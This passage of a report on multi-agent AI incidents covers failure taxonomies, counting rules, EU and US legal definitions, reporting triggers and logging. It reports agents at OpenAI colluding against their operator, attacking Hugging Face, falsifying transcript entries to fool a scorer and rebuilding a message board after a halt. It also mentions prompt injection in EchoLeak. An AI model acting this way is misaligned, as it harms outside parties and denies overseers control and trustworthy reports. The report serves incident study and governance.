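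"Conflict" is broader here than in everyday speech. It covers any outcome that could have been better for one agent without being worse for another, when the agents' goals differ but are not completely opposed. Overfishing a shared lake counts, even if nobody is hostile. "Collusion" usually means secretive cooperation at someone else's expense, but Hammond and colleagues also use the term for agents that merely share an undesirable goal.

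They add seven risk factors, which are mechanisms that can lead to any of the three failure modes:

- **Information asymmetries:** some agents know things that others do not.
- **Network effects:** small changes in the agents or their connections greatly change how the whole group behaves.
- **Selection pressures:** training, competition and users' choices favour undesirable behaviour.
- **Destabilising dynamics:** agents that adapt to one another create feedback loops and become unpredictable.
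- **Commitment and trust:** agents miss out on mutual gains because they cannot make believable promises, or they use commitments to threaten others.
- **Emergent agency:** a group develops goals or abilities that its members do not have individually.
- **Multi-agent security:** groups of agents create new ways to attack and new weaknesses.

The factors overlap, and Hammond and colleagues do not consider the list complete. But a classification without the factors would miss five of the report's 13 case studies, which have risk factors but none of the three failure modes. One is the flash crash of 2010, which involved network effects and destabilising dynamics. In another, a model repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles. By the eighth rewrite, the share of factual questions it could answer correctly from the text had fallen from about 96% to under 60%. The agents' goals do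 not explain this result, so a scheme that sorts failures by goals cannot classify it.

### Sorting by what went wrong in the transcript

For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) read more than 150 transcripts from five systems of cooperating agents and noted what had gone wrong. They grouped these notes into the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which has 14 failure modes in three categories. The table shows each one's share of all the failures found in over 200 transcripts from seven systems.

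| Category | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| Specification issues (42%) | Repeating steps (17%), disobeying the task specification (11%), not recognising when to stop (10%), losing the conversation history (3%), disobeying an assigned role (0.5%) |
| Inter-agent misalignment (37%) | Acting against one's own reasoning (14%), not asking for clarification (12%), drifting off the task (7%), restarting the conversation (2%), withholding information (2%), ignoring another agent's input (0.2%) |
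| Task verification (21%) | Stopping too early (8%), checking too little or not at all (7%), checking incorrectly (7%) |

These figures are from April 2025. In a version from October 2025, the three categories are at about 44%, 32% and 24%. Its dataset, *MAD*, contains 1,642 transcripts, each labeled yes or no for each of the 14 failure modes, so one transcript can have several failure modes.

Cemri and colleagues measured agreement between annotators with Cohen's kappa:

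kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 0 means people agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. If two people agree on 90% of their answers but would agree on 80% by chance, kappa is (0.9 − 0.8) ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 0.5.

Three annotators first tried MAST on five transcripts, and their agreement was low, with a kappa of only 0.24. They discussed their disagreements and rewrote, split and merged the definitions. They then reached 0.92 and 0.84 on two further sets of five transcripts, and 0.79 on two systems that had not been used to develop MAST. This shows that people can apply MAST consistently, but these annotators had spent hours working out the definitions together.

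OpenAI's o1 model labelled most of the transcripts. It missed 23% of the failures that experts had found, so the frequencies in the table are rough. It still gave the same answers as the experts 94% of the time, because most failure modes are absent from most transcripts and "no" is usually the right answer.

MAST also covers interaction between agents less than its name suggests. The most common mode in its "inter-agent" category is acting against one's own reasoning, which an agent can do alone. The two modes that most clearly require a second agent, withholding information from it and ignoring its input, make up less than 2% of failures. In one of MAST's examples of withholding, an agent in charge of a phone app learned that the username had to be a phone number but did not tell its supervisor, which kept trying to log in with an email address.

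Even so, interaction problems are not necessarily rare in these transcripts. *EAIR* (2026) used an AI agent to search 100 of them for interaction risks and reported at least one risk in 29 of them. In a pattern that recurred across systems, one agent passed on something uncertain and the next treated it as an established fact.

Cemri and colleagues define failure as the team not achieving its task. They deliberately left out cost, efficiency and security, so a team that completed its task by breaking into someone's server might not count as having failed. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) searched 600 of the transcripts for one kind of clash over shared data and found none. It concludes that such clashes are a separate kind of problem from the task failures that MAST describes. Runaway costs are a third kind, and *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026)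 cites a separate catalogue of 63 incidents that include endless loops and unlimited retries.

### Sorting by who can intervene

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, wrote for organisations that control all the agents involved. The authors work at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation. They chose six failure modes that they considered especially important and did not count how often each occurs:

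- **Cascading reliability failures:** one agent's errors spread through the group and grow.
- **Inter-agent communication failures:** agents misunderstand one another, lose information or talk in circles.
- **Monoculture collapse:** agents built on similar models fail on the same input.
- **Conformity bias:** agents reinforce one another's errors instead of checking them.
- **Deficient theory of mind:** agents make wrong assumptions about what others know, want or will do.
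- **Mixed motive dynamics:** agents pursue goals that make sense individually but lead to a bad result together.

This list separates cascades from correlated failures, whereas Hammond and colleagues put both under network effects. Reid and colleagues focus on unreliable agents rather than deceptive ones, and they leave out agents that belong to different organisations.

Reid and colleagues filled the second gap in August 2026 with three tiers of shared governance: singular, for agents inside one organisation; federated, for agents on a shared platform with agreed rules; and open, for agents in environments such as the public internet. Each tier keeps the risks of the one before and adds new ones, and a single organisation can do less about the risks at each successive tier.

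A tier describes how people deployed the agents and doesn't cover what the agents did afterwards. OpenAI ran its tests under singular governance, but the tests harmed Hugging Face, which had no say in them. A report that gave only the original tier would mislead readers about who needed to act.

### Systemic risks and security risks

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) covers harm to large parts of society. The researchers reviewed earlier work and examined two hypothetical settings, an electricity network and a social welfare system. They looked in each for emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour of the whole system that nobody could deduce from its parts. They classified it using Fromm's typology, which distinguishes kinds of feedback between the parts and the whole.

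They describe five patterns and group the risks that follow from them in a taxonomy:

- herding by trading agents, which makes prices unstable
- tacit collusion in the energy market
- chaotic markets when different kinds of agents interact
- communication that emerges among the agents themselves
- implicit social scoring in the welfare system

Working from scenarios lets Darius and colleagues consider harms that have not happened yet, but it gives no information about how likely those harms are.

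In December 2025, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit organisation, published a list of ten risks for agentic applications, classified by what can go wrong with security (OWASP, 2025). Three are particularly relevant to groups of agents. In Microsoft's summary, insecure inter-agent communication means that someone fakes, intercepts or manipulates messages between agents. Cascading failures occur when one fault spreads across agents, tools and workflows. Rogue agents behave harmfully beyond their intended scope because they drift or someone has compromised them.

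According to SC Media, OWASP's description of cascading failures includes visible symptoms, such as a failure spreading rapidly or moving from one customer's systems to another's. This helps people reporting incidents, who may see the symptoms long before anyone knows the cause. The entry for rogue agents can apply to a single agent. OWASP's example is an incident at the software company Replit that involved one coding agent.

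### Four cases under the same schemes

The table applies the schemes to four cases from earlier sections. Most of the schemes are older than the cases, so assigning labels requires judgement. For price matching, the table uses the risk factors that Hammond and colleagues assign to a similar case, the German petrol stations.

| Scheme | Hugging Face swarm | Flooded job queue | Three-agent conflict | Tacit price matching |
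|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammond and colleagues: failure modes | Collusion | Conflict | Conflict | Collusion |
| Hammond and colleagues: risk factors | Selection pressures, network effects, emergent agency, multi-agent security | Network effects | Information asymmetries, destabilising dynamics, commitment and trust | Selection pressures, emergent agency |
| MAST | Disobeying the task specification, drifting off the task | Repeating steps | Not asking for clarification | None |
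| Reid and colleagues: failure modes | Cascading reliability failures, conformity bias | Monoculture collapse, mixed motive dynamics | Deficient theory of mind, mixed motive dynamics | Outside its scope |
| Reid and colleagues: tiers | Singular, with harm outside it | Singular | Singular | Federated or open |
| Darius and colleagues: patterns | Emergent communication | Herding | None | Tacit collusion |
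| OWASP: multi-agent entries | Rogue agents | None | Rogue agents | None |

The schemes agree most on price matching, which Hammond and colleagues and Darius and colleagues both classify as collusion. It fits neither MAST nor the OWASP entries, because each pricing agent does its task and has no security flaw.

They agree least on the swarm, and several of its labels are correct at once. Agents cooperated against their operator's wishes, a mistaken belief about the scorer spread among them, and some justified the attack by pointing to their peers. Choosing only one label would leave out two of these facts.

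OWASP's entry on communication covers fake or altered messages, so it is a poor fit for the swarm, even though messages were central to the swarm. The agents had started signing their messages to prevent impersonation, and the messages that drew them into the attack were genuine. More secure communication could have made the swarm work better.

A failure's label can depend on how a reporter describes the agents' goals, as in the job queue example. The same 2.4 million requests are a conflict over a limited resource if each agent was trying to get its own job done, but miscoordination if the agents were all working for one company that wanted as many jobs done as possible.

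None of the schemes records the channel through which the agents affected one another, such as a software repository, a queue, a shared computer or public price listings. They also don't record how many agents and operators took part, or whether the harm would have happened without the interaction. The tiers come closest to covering operators, but they describe rules rather than the number of operators.

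Existing databases are unlikely to fill these gaps. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* notes that interaction between agents and people is among the least consistently recorded details in public incident databases. Interaction between agents is probably even harder to record, because the person who reports the harm may not know that a second agent was involved.

### Five fields instead of one label

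An incident report could record these facts in five separate fields. The four cases would then look like this:

| Field | Hugging Face swarm | Flooded job queue | Three-agent conflict | Tacit price matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Unwanted cooperation, spreading error | Clash, shared error | Clash | Unwanted cooperation |
| Channel | Messages in a software repository | The queue | Shared files and programs | Public price listings |
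| Relation between the agents | Separate tasks, no planned contact | Rivals for the same capacity | Incompatible orders | Competing sellers |
| Operators | One | One | One | One per shop |
| Kind of harm | Intrusion at another company | Wasted computing capacity | Sabotage and lost work | Overcharged buyers |

Recording the mechanism of a failure suggests what might have prevented it. The channel shows an investigator where to look for evidence and what to close. The relation between the agents helps show whether their cooperation was a problem, since sharing discoveries would have been welcome in a team that OpenAI had designed. The number of operators indicates how many organisations hold records and have to act. The kind of harm helps determine how serious the event was and which laws apply. The OECD's reporting form already has a mandatory field for type of harm, so the other four fields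 would be the main additions.

A single label mixes these facts together. "Collusion" covers both the swarm, which involved tens of thousands of messages, and the price matching, which involved none. The two cases differ in every field except mechanism, so a regulator who counted both as collusion would learn little about how to prevent either.

Five fields with five options each give 25 options in total but can describe 5⁵ = 3,125 combinations. A single list would need 3,125 entries to make the same distinctions.

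Separate fields also limit the damage when reporters disagree. Suppose two reporters choose the same option in any one field 80% of the time, and their disagreements are independent across fields. They would agree on all five fields only 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% of the time, so if each combination were a single label, they would disagree on two thirds of incidents. With separate fields, they would still agree on the channel 80% of the time, and somebody could use those answers to estimate how many incidents passed through shared code.

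Some incidents need more than one answer in a single field of an incident form. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) lets a failure have several labels because several causes can interact, but the label counts then don't add up to the number of incidents. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) solves this in its use of MAST by choosing one main failure mode and listing any others as secondary. A human reviewer and an AI judge agreed on the main failure mode in 87.5% of the 40 transcripts checked. An incident form could likewise record one main mechanism and list any others as secondary.

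### The case for a short list

The more finely a scheme divides failures, the harder it is to apply consistently. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), agreement between annotators was low at first (kappa of about 0.3 to 0.4), largely because of borderline cases and different readings of fine-grained failure types. In a later check, a second annotator labelled four fields separately: the source of the failure, the stage of work, the capability involved and the type of failure. Kappa for each field was between 0.61 and 0.79. Separating the fields may have helped, but the second annotator also had 14 years of experience in computer science and practised on other examples first.

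Even researchers can make mistakes when using a long list of failure types. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares three failures with MAST and reports that one does not fit any single entry well. It gives 2.4 as the closest entry and describes that entry as agents settling on different interpretations of the same target, but in Cemri and colleagues' list, 2.4 is withholding information.

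Most people who report incidents will have less practice than these researchers, and they will not be able to meet and discuss the definitions. Yes-or-no questions could help them. *AgentRx* (2026) used a checklist of such questions to choose one label for the critical step of each failure, and its annotators reached near-perfect agreement. For mechanism, a short list could look like this:

- **Shared error:** did several agents make the same mistake without getting it from one another?
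- **Spreading error:** did a mistake, an instruction or a goal pass from one agent to another?
- **Clash:** did agents get in one another's way, whether or not they meant to?
- **Unwanted cooperation:** did agents help one another in a way that harmed others or defeated the purpose of the setting?
- **Unknown:** is there too little information to tell?

"Clash" covers both miscoordination and conflict, so a reporter does not have to determine the goals of the agents in the job queue. "Unknown" is an option because forcing reporters to guess between a shared error and a spreading one would make the counts inaccurate. A registry would still have to test these questions by having people who did not help write them classify real reports.

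A short list of categories loses detail that developers need. Cemri and colleagues point out that an agent may lack information because another agent withheld it, or because the agent itself ignored the message or lost part of the conversation. Each cause has a different remedy, but telling them apart requires the transcripts, which a customer or an affected company will rarely have. It makes more sense for the reporter to choose from a few broad options and for an investigator to add a more specific label later.

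Better labels cannot remove every disagreement. In *MASIF* (2026), four AI models searched the same transcripts for hidden failures. They disagreed mainly about how finely to divide the failures and where one event ended and the next began. Broader categories help with disagreements about how finely to divide failures, but they don't settle where each event begins and ends.

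## What counts as one reportable event

Reporting or counting events requires first deciding what unit to count, where an event begins and ends, how serious it must be, and whether it must have harmed anyone. These decisions are harder when many agents are involved.

### One case, several counts

AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 runs and treats them as one incident because they clustered into a few connected behaviours. The investigation found no resulting real-world harm, so a registry that records only harmful events would not include any of them.

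The list of actions matters most to the people the agents targeted. Runs are the right unit for a failure rate, which here is about 1 in 12. Dividing the 19 actions by the 122 runs would overstate it at almost 1 in 6, because a single agent took many of the actions. Counting runs also allows a comparison between models. Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). For someone asking what to change, it makes most sense to count one incident, since most of the actions came from the same line of activity.

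A single report can give all these numbers, but a registry has to use one unit consistently, or nobody can compare its totals.

### Where an event begins and ends

The attack on Hugging Face has several possible starting points. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, but the message board dates from 8 July and the first known note to another agent from 12 May. A report that starts on 11 July leaves out all the warnings, while one that starts on 12 May includes two months in which the agents mostly did no harm to outsiders. A registry could avoid the choice by recording the dates of both the first known step and the first harm.

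When an event ends is also open to argument. On 19 July, agents built on another model used material that earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator access at OpenAI. It seems more workable to merge acts that jointly produced one harm, and to keep separate but linked records for acts that produced different harms. The intrusions at Hugging Face and OpenAI would then be two events. The alternative is to merge every act with any earlier act it makes use of, which would make the OpenAI intrusion part of the Hugging Face incident, but would also add anything agents do years later with an old password.

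### Merging and splitting in the Agent Incident Registry

In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) catalogue 487 agent-related events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. They searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories and press reports, and found 602 candidates. To find duplicates, they looked for shared identifiers, sources or quotations, matching companies and dates, and similar titles. A curator checked every proposed match. Merging 115 duplicates reduced the total to 487, and counting them separately would have made it 24% higher.

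The registry's main rules are:

- Several reports of the same event make one record.
- A campaign makes one record, however many victims, files or downloads it involves.
- A security flaw and a later attack that exploits it make two records only if the attack has its own source and raises its own question about actual harm.

Under these rules, an attack by 700 agents counts the same as a mistake by one. Suppose a registry holds nine incidents with one agent each and one incident with 700. The group incident makes up 10% of the records but 99% of the agents. Someone who read only the first figure might conclude that groups hardly matter. Recording the number of agents in each incident would prevent this.

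Kumar and colleagues also record whether a real party suffered a real consequence, which depends heavily on how the event became public:

| How the event became public | Records | With actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Flaw disclosed by its finder | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Of the 487 records, 184 (38%) involve actual harm. Excluding disclosed flaws and demonstrations from the registry would raise this share to 89%, although the agents would be no more dangerous. Kumar and colleagues therefore warn against using their figures as failure rates. They cite NASA's voluntary aviation reporting system as a precedent, because NASA also merges reports of the same incident and states that the reports cannot show how often incidents happen.

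Requiring a reportable event to involve harm would remove 303 of the 487 records. The OECD's public monitor of AI news keeps events without harm but classes them as hazards. One entry, *Risks of Autonomous AI Agent Interactions and Governance Challenges*, covers research on how errors can escalate when agents interact. According to its AI-generated explanation, it is classed as a hazard because no harmful event actually occurred. The entry also covers new platforms where agents manage identities and money, so a single entry can combine rather different subjects.

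### "Serious incident" in European law

Under the EU's AI Act, a serious incident is "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that causes one of four kinds of harm, whether directly or indirectly. As DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, quotes them, these are:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
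- serious harm to property or the environment

The reporting duty in Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers only providers of high-risk systems, a legal category that includes some systems used in critical infrastructure. Pustozerova and colleagues say the duty starts on 2 August 2026, but Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

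Suppose agents from three providers help to balance an electricity network. Each stays within its instructions, but their combined adjustments cause a lasting blackout. The blackout could qualify as an incident even though the phrase "an AI system" suggests a single cause, because the definition includes harm that follows "indirectly" and doesn't require a system to be the only cause. But each provider has to decide whether its own system had an incident or malfunctioned. All three could find that their own agents worked as designed and report nothing.

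Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, criticise the European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 for assuming that an incident involves a single system and a single occurrence. They want the guidance to state that unexpected behaviour can come from interaction between systems. That would help in the blackout example, because a provider could no longer stop investigating just because it found no fault in its own agent. The Act is broad enough to allow such a statement.

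Many agents run on the most capable general-purpose models, which come under separate rules. The European Commission (2025) does not cover the reporting duty of these models' providers in this draft guidance. The *Code of Practice* for such models sets out how providers can meet that duty. Signing it is voluntary, and the Commission promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty.

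The safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), adopts the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. It also sets reporting rules for serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). The Act does not list such breaches as a separate kind of harm, so it is unclear whether one that causes none of the four harms is reportable. Herbosch argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

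The *Code of Practice* is better suited to joint harm than Article 73. A provider must report if its model's involvement directly or indirectly led to the harm, or if the provider suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that it did. The agent need not have malfunctioned. The Code also lists collusion, mis-coordination and conflict with other AI systems among the possible sources of risk.

If agents from three signatories cause a breach together, all three may have to report it. Each report must include the model involved, the chain of events, and the start and end dates, but doesn't have to include a common reference number. The regulator could therefore receive three reports of one event, with three different start dates, and would have to merge them. A signatory can put several similar incidents into one report, but the chapter has no provision for several signatories to report one incident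 together.

### "Critical safety incident" in California and New York

The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has a much higher threshold. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A critical safety incident is one of four things:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
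- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise "from a single incident involving a frontier model", and the model must give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control.

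SB 53 does not define "single incident", so whether the law applies can depend on how losses are grouped. If agents cause 1,000 losses of $2 million each, the total easily crosses the threshold if the losses count as one incident, but each loss falls far short of it if they are counted separately. The main argument for treating them as one incident would be that the agents were linked to one another.

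A second problem arises if the agents come from several developers. Suppose models from ten developers cause $150 million of damage each, or $1.5 billion together. Removing any one model would still leave $1.35 billion of damage, above the threshold, so each developer could argue that its own model made no difference to whether the harm was catastrophic. A court might well still find a tenth of the damage "material", but the law sets no figure. The law is clearer when several models come from one developer, because a developer must report incidents involving "one or more of its frontier models".

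Only the deception clause could plausibly have covered the Hugging Face attack, because no one reported any injuries or damage near $1 billion. Some agents falsified entries in their own transcripts. The clause exempts evaluations designed to elicit deception, but OpenAI had designed its test to measure attacks on software. OpenAI could still argue that a few small falsifications, aimed at an automated scorer, did not materially increase a catastrophic risk.

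The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley. It does not count a fall in the value of shares as property damage, so a crash like that of May 2010 would not reach $1 billion through falling share prices alone. It also lets a large developer argue that another person, entity or factor was responsible for the harm. If several developers' agents were involved, each developer could argue that another was responsible, but this would not remove the duty to report.

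| Definition | Is actual harm necessary? | Would harm by several providers' agents qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Yes | Probably, if the systems are high-risk, but each provider may find no fault in its own |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, though the position of cybersecurity breaches is unclear | Yes, for each signatory whose model was involved |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, except for deception of the developer | Only for a developer whose model contributed materially |
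| New York's RAISE Act | The same as SB 53 | The same as SB 53 |

### Reporting without harm: loss of separation

All four definitions would miss most of the early warnings in the cases of 2026. The *Code of Practice* defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise", but it asks for data on near misses only in reports on actual incidents. Two engineers looking at the same message board can also disagree about whether an incident "could have" happened.

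Air traffic control avoids that argument by measuring distance. In much of the airspace that radar covers, controllers keep aircraft at cruising height at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Two aircraft that are 4 miles and 800 feet apart have lost separation, and the controllers must report it, but two that are 4 miles and 1,200 feet apart have not. Nobody needs to show that a collision was likely, that a pilot made a mistake or that the passengers noticed anything.

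Separation is also a property of a pair of aircraft. Two aircraft can be too close even when each is at the height and on the course its pilot was told to fly, and an inspector who examined only one of them would find nothing wrong. Similarly, agents' transcripts can look harmless until someone compares them.

Closer aircraft are more likely to collide, but it is much less certain which measurements of a group of agents predict harm. Radar also records the distance between aircraft whether or not an airline wants it to, while a company will find messages between its agents only if it looks for them. A threshold of this kind could therefore favor companies that don't look, unless companies are also required to measure.

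### Four candidate triggers for agents

The triggers below are proposals. None of the four definitions contains them, and the numbers are starting points that somebody would have to test.

| Proposed trigger | What to measure | Possible threshold | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsanctioned channel | Runs that exchange material by a route their operator did not intend | Two runs | Notes in OpenAI's package repository |
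| Repeated prohibited action | Runs in one day that break the same rule | More than chance would explain | Hundreds of agents joining the attack on Hugging Face |
| Runaway resource use | Requests or spending by the whole group | Ten times the planned amount | 2.4 million requests to a job queue that accepted 117 |
| Failed halt | Agents still active after a stop command, or new runs that resume the activity | One case | The second message board, built after OpenAI had cleared the first |

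The first trigger would have applied on 13 May, when other agents at OpenAI found the first notes and added their own. That was more than eight weeks before the attack. A threshold of two runs is low, but isolated runs should not exchange anything, so any exchange means the isolation has failed.

For repeated actions, the reporting threshold has to depend on the number of runs. Suppose agents break a certain rule in 1 of every 1,000 runs, independently, and a company has 1,000 runs a day. The average is one violation a day, and the chance of exactly k violations is about e⁻¹ ÷ k!. If the threshold is five a day, it will be reached on about 0.37% of days, or about 1.3 false alarms a year. If the company grows to 10,000 runs a day, the average rises to ten, and five or more violations will occur on 97% of days. Raising the threshold to 20 would bring false alarms back to about 1.3 a year.

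Deliberate experiments need an exemption from reporting, or researchers who study collusion would have to report their own results as incidents. SB 53 exempts evaluations designed to elicit deception. But the Hugging Face attack and the AISI case both began in tests, so an exemption should end as soon as the agents affect anything outside the test.

### Too many reports or too few

A low reporting threshold produces many reports of events that would have caused no harm, but it can still be worthwhile. Suppose a report costs $2,000 to write and read, and acting on a genuine warning has a 50% chance of preventing a $1 million loss. A genuine warning is then worth $500,000 on average, so reporting pays for itself if more than 1 report in 250 is genuine.

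This calculation is too generous because it treats each report on its own. People who have read 249 false alarms will read the next report less carefully. The OpenAI staff who let the test continue after the alert of 27 June might also have let it continue after further alerts.

Two levels of reporting would probably be a better compromise. A company would record internally every event that met a trigger, and report it to an outside body only if it affected someone else's systems, continued after an attempt to stop it or met two triggers at once. OpenAI's May notes would have gone into the internal record. The second message board would have required an outside report, because it met the triggers for an unsanctioned channel and a failed halt. A registry should also count such reports separately from harmful incidents, or a company that looks carefully for warnings will appear more dangerous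 than one that doesn't.

### A wrong stock figure

An invented example shows how far the definitions can diverge. A supplier sells work gloves through an online marketplace and has 12,000 boxes in stock. Its stock agent has instructions to publish the number on the warehouse's daily form. One Monday the form lists the stock in cartons of ten instead of single boxes, so the agent publishes a stock of 1,200.

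Three companies buy these gloves through forty purchasing agents: 20 at the first company, 12 at the second and 8 at the third. Each agent normally orders 100 boxes a week, with instructions to double the order if published stock falls below 2,000. All forty double their orders, and the total rises from 4,000 boxes to 8,000. The marketplace's pricing agent is allowed to raise a price by up to 25% when demand doubles, and it raises the price from $8 to $10. The marketplace bills the whole week's orders at the new price. On Wednesday a clerk at the supplier notices the mistake.

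The buyers have paid $2 too much for each of 8,000 boxes, or $16,000 in total, because of a shortage that never existed. All 42 agents followed their instructions. They run on models from two developers, and five organisations operate them: the supplier, the marketplace and the three buyers.

This should count as one event. One wrong figure caused the orders to double, and the combined orders raised the price, so the overpayment is a single harm that the agents produced together. If each buyer filed a report and nobody merged them, a registry would show three unexplained price rises, costing $8,000, $4,800 and $3,200.

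| Definition | Does it cover the example? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | Yes | Financial loss counts as harm to property |
| Agent Incident Registry | Yes, as one record | Agents acted and buyers lost money, though a public source would have to describe it |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Probably not | The agents are unlikely to be high-risk systems, and the harm is small |
| EU Code of Practice | Probably not | A loss of $16,000 is unlikely to be serious harm to property |
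| SB 53 and RAISE Act | No | The loss is far below $1 billion, and no agent did any of the listed things |

The two American laws would not cover the example even if the loss reached $1 billion, because no agent helped with a weapon, did something that would be a crime if a person did it, or evaded anyone's control. The laws therefore largely exclude harm from agents that all follow their instructions, however large the loss.

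The proposed triggers miss the example too. The agents communicated through a public stock listing, which is a permitted channel, and broke no rule. Orders only doubled, and nobody tried to stop the agents before the clerk found the mistake. Another trigger could be many agents changing their behaviour in the same way within a few hours. Only the marketplace could apply it across all forty agents, because each buyer sees only its own orders.

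## What must be logged

In the example of the wrong stock figure, three buyers overpaid $16,000 for gloves, and none could have found out why from its own records. Each buyer knew what its agents had ordered, the supplier knew what it had published, and the marketplace knew how its price had changed. To explain the price rise, someone would have to combine records from all five organisations, and each would need to have been keeping the right records before anything went wrong.

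### Four questions

An investigator needs to know who acted, on whose instruction, having read what, and with what effect.

To show who acted, the log has to identify the individual run, the model version and the organisation operating it. A product name alone would not distinguish between the first buyer's 20 purchasing agents, which all ran on the same software. The log also has to record the instruction an agent acted on and the person or agent that gave it. In a team, an instruction may pass through several agents and change on the way.

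The log needs a copy of whatever an agent read, or its version number. Reads are easy to forget to log because they change nothing, but the purchasing agents doubled their orders only because of a listing they had read. A link to that listing would be little use by Thursday, when the page would show the corrected figure.

Finally, evidence of an effect should come from the system that changed, such as an airline's database, and not only from the agent's transcript.

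### Records that explain one agent

Ezell and colleagues start from possible causes and work out which records would reveal each one. They distinguish three kinds of cause:

| Cause | What it covers | Records that help |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data, training methods, standing instructions from the developer, the harness | Those instructions, harness logs, technical documentation, history of changes |
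| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the information available | The user's request, web pages the agent read, each tool's version, state and errors |
| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly | The model's written reasoning, its answers and its actions |

"Cognitive error" here means a visible flaw in behaviour. Suppose a coding agent has to add subscription payments to a website. It might overlook code that already exists, fail to realise that subscribers pay every month, choose to build its own card form when a safer one is available, or leave out error handling. All four could lead to the same customer complaint, but each needs a different fix.

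Records of the model's reasoning and actions help investigators identify all three kinds of cause, although Ezell and colleagues caution that written reasoning does not always match how a model reached its answer. Public accounts of EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft's Copilot that they use as a case study, lack such records, so it is unclear whether the assistant mistook the commands hidden in an email for its user's or recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway.

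Ezell and colleagues propose that an incident report include only part of this material: redacted logs, the exact version of the system and a description of its tools. Developers would keep the rest for investigators who ask, including complete logs and the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it. They would also keep the settings needed to run the agent again and give investigators secure access to the same model, since anyone testing for an interaction failure would need both.

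### What a group of agents adds

Pustozerova and colleagues drew on 23 experts from universities and companies to list what a report on an attacked agent should contain. They add three things to the earlier framework: everything an agent reads from and writes to its memory, the chain of delegation with its trust boundaries, and the group's structure with all messages between its members.

A trust boundary separates sources that an agent may obey from those it should check first. For example, a company might let its agents take orders from one another but have them treat messages from outsiders only as information. Without a record of that boundary, an investigator cannot tell whether an agent that obeyed an outsider broke a rule.

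The delegation record should also show whose permissions the agent used. If an agent deletes a folder while using an employee's login, an ordinary log will show the employee's name. Pustozerova and colleagues propose recording whether the agent acted as that person or under its own identity.

Several of the items they would record pair what the design allowed with what happened: the tools available and the tools used, the autonomy permitted and the autonomy exercised, and the planned and actual structure of the group. In OpenAI's July test, the plan called for isolated agents, but about 1,200 agents exchanged messages. Comparing the planned and actual structure would have exposed the unsanctioned channel, but only if someone had recorded which agents wrote to the package repository and which read from it.

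The list is informed opinion. Nobody has tested whether these records help investigators explain incidents better, and Pustozerova and colleagues leave open which items should be mandatory. A company that can't log everything should probably start with what agents read and what they delegate. A tool's documentation will often still be available after an incident, but the contents of a web page or a temporary memory may not be.

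### Following a request from agent to agent

Software engineers already have a method for connecting records from many programs, called distributed tracing. They use it for websites, where one click can set dozens of programs to work. Suppose an office manager asks an agent to arrange lunch for 30 people:

1. The agent's software creates a trace identifier, a long random number that we can call T. It records the agent's work as action 1 of trace T.
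2. The agent starts a sub-agent to order the food and passes on T and the number 1. The sub-agent's software records action 2, with action 1 as its parent.
3. The sub-agent writes to a caterer's agent and passes on T and the number 2. The caterer's software records action 3, with action 2 as its parent.
4. When 300 sandwiches arrive, an investigator collects every record marked T and follows the parents back from action 3.

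If action 1 was a request for 30 lunches and action 2 was a request for 300, the sub-agent introduced the error. Real traces use random numbers for the actions as well, so that two companies don't choose the same one.

The method depends on each program passing the identifiers to the next, and a saved file usually contains none. When an agent reads a file that another agent wrote yesterday, it has a different trace identifier, and nothing in the trace connects the two agents. The notes in OpenAI's repository and the public price listings in Anthropic's simulated markets are both saved records of this kind. Ordinary tracing therefore works better for agents designed to work as a team than for agents that nobody expected to interact.

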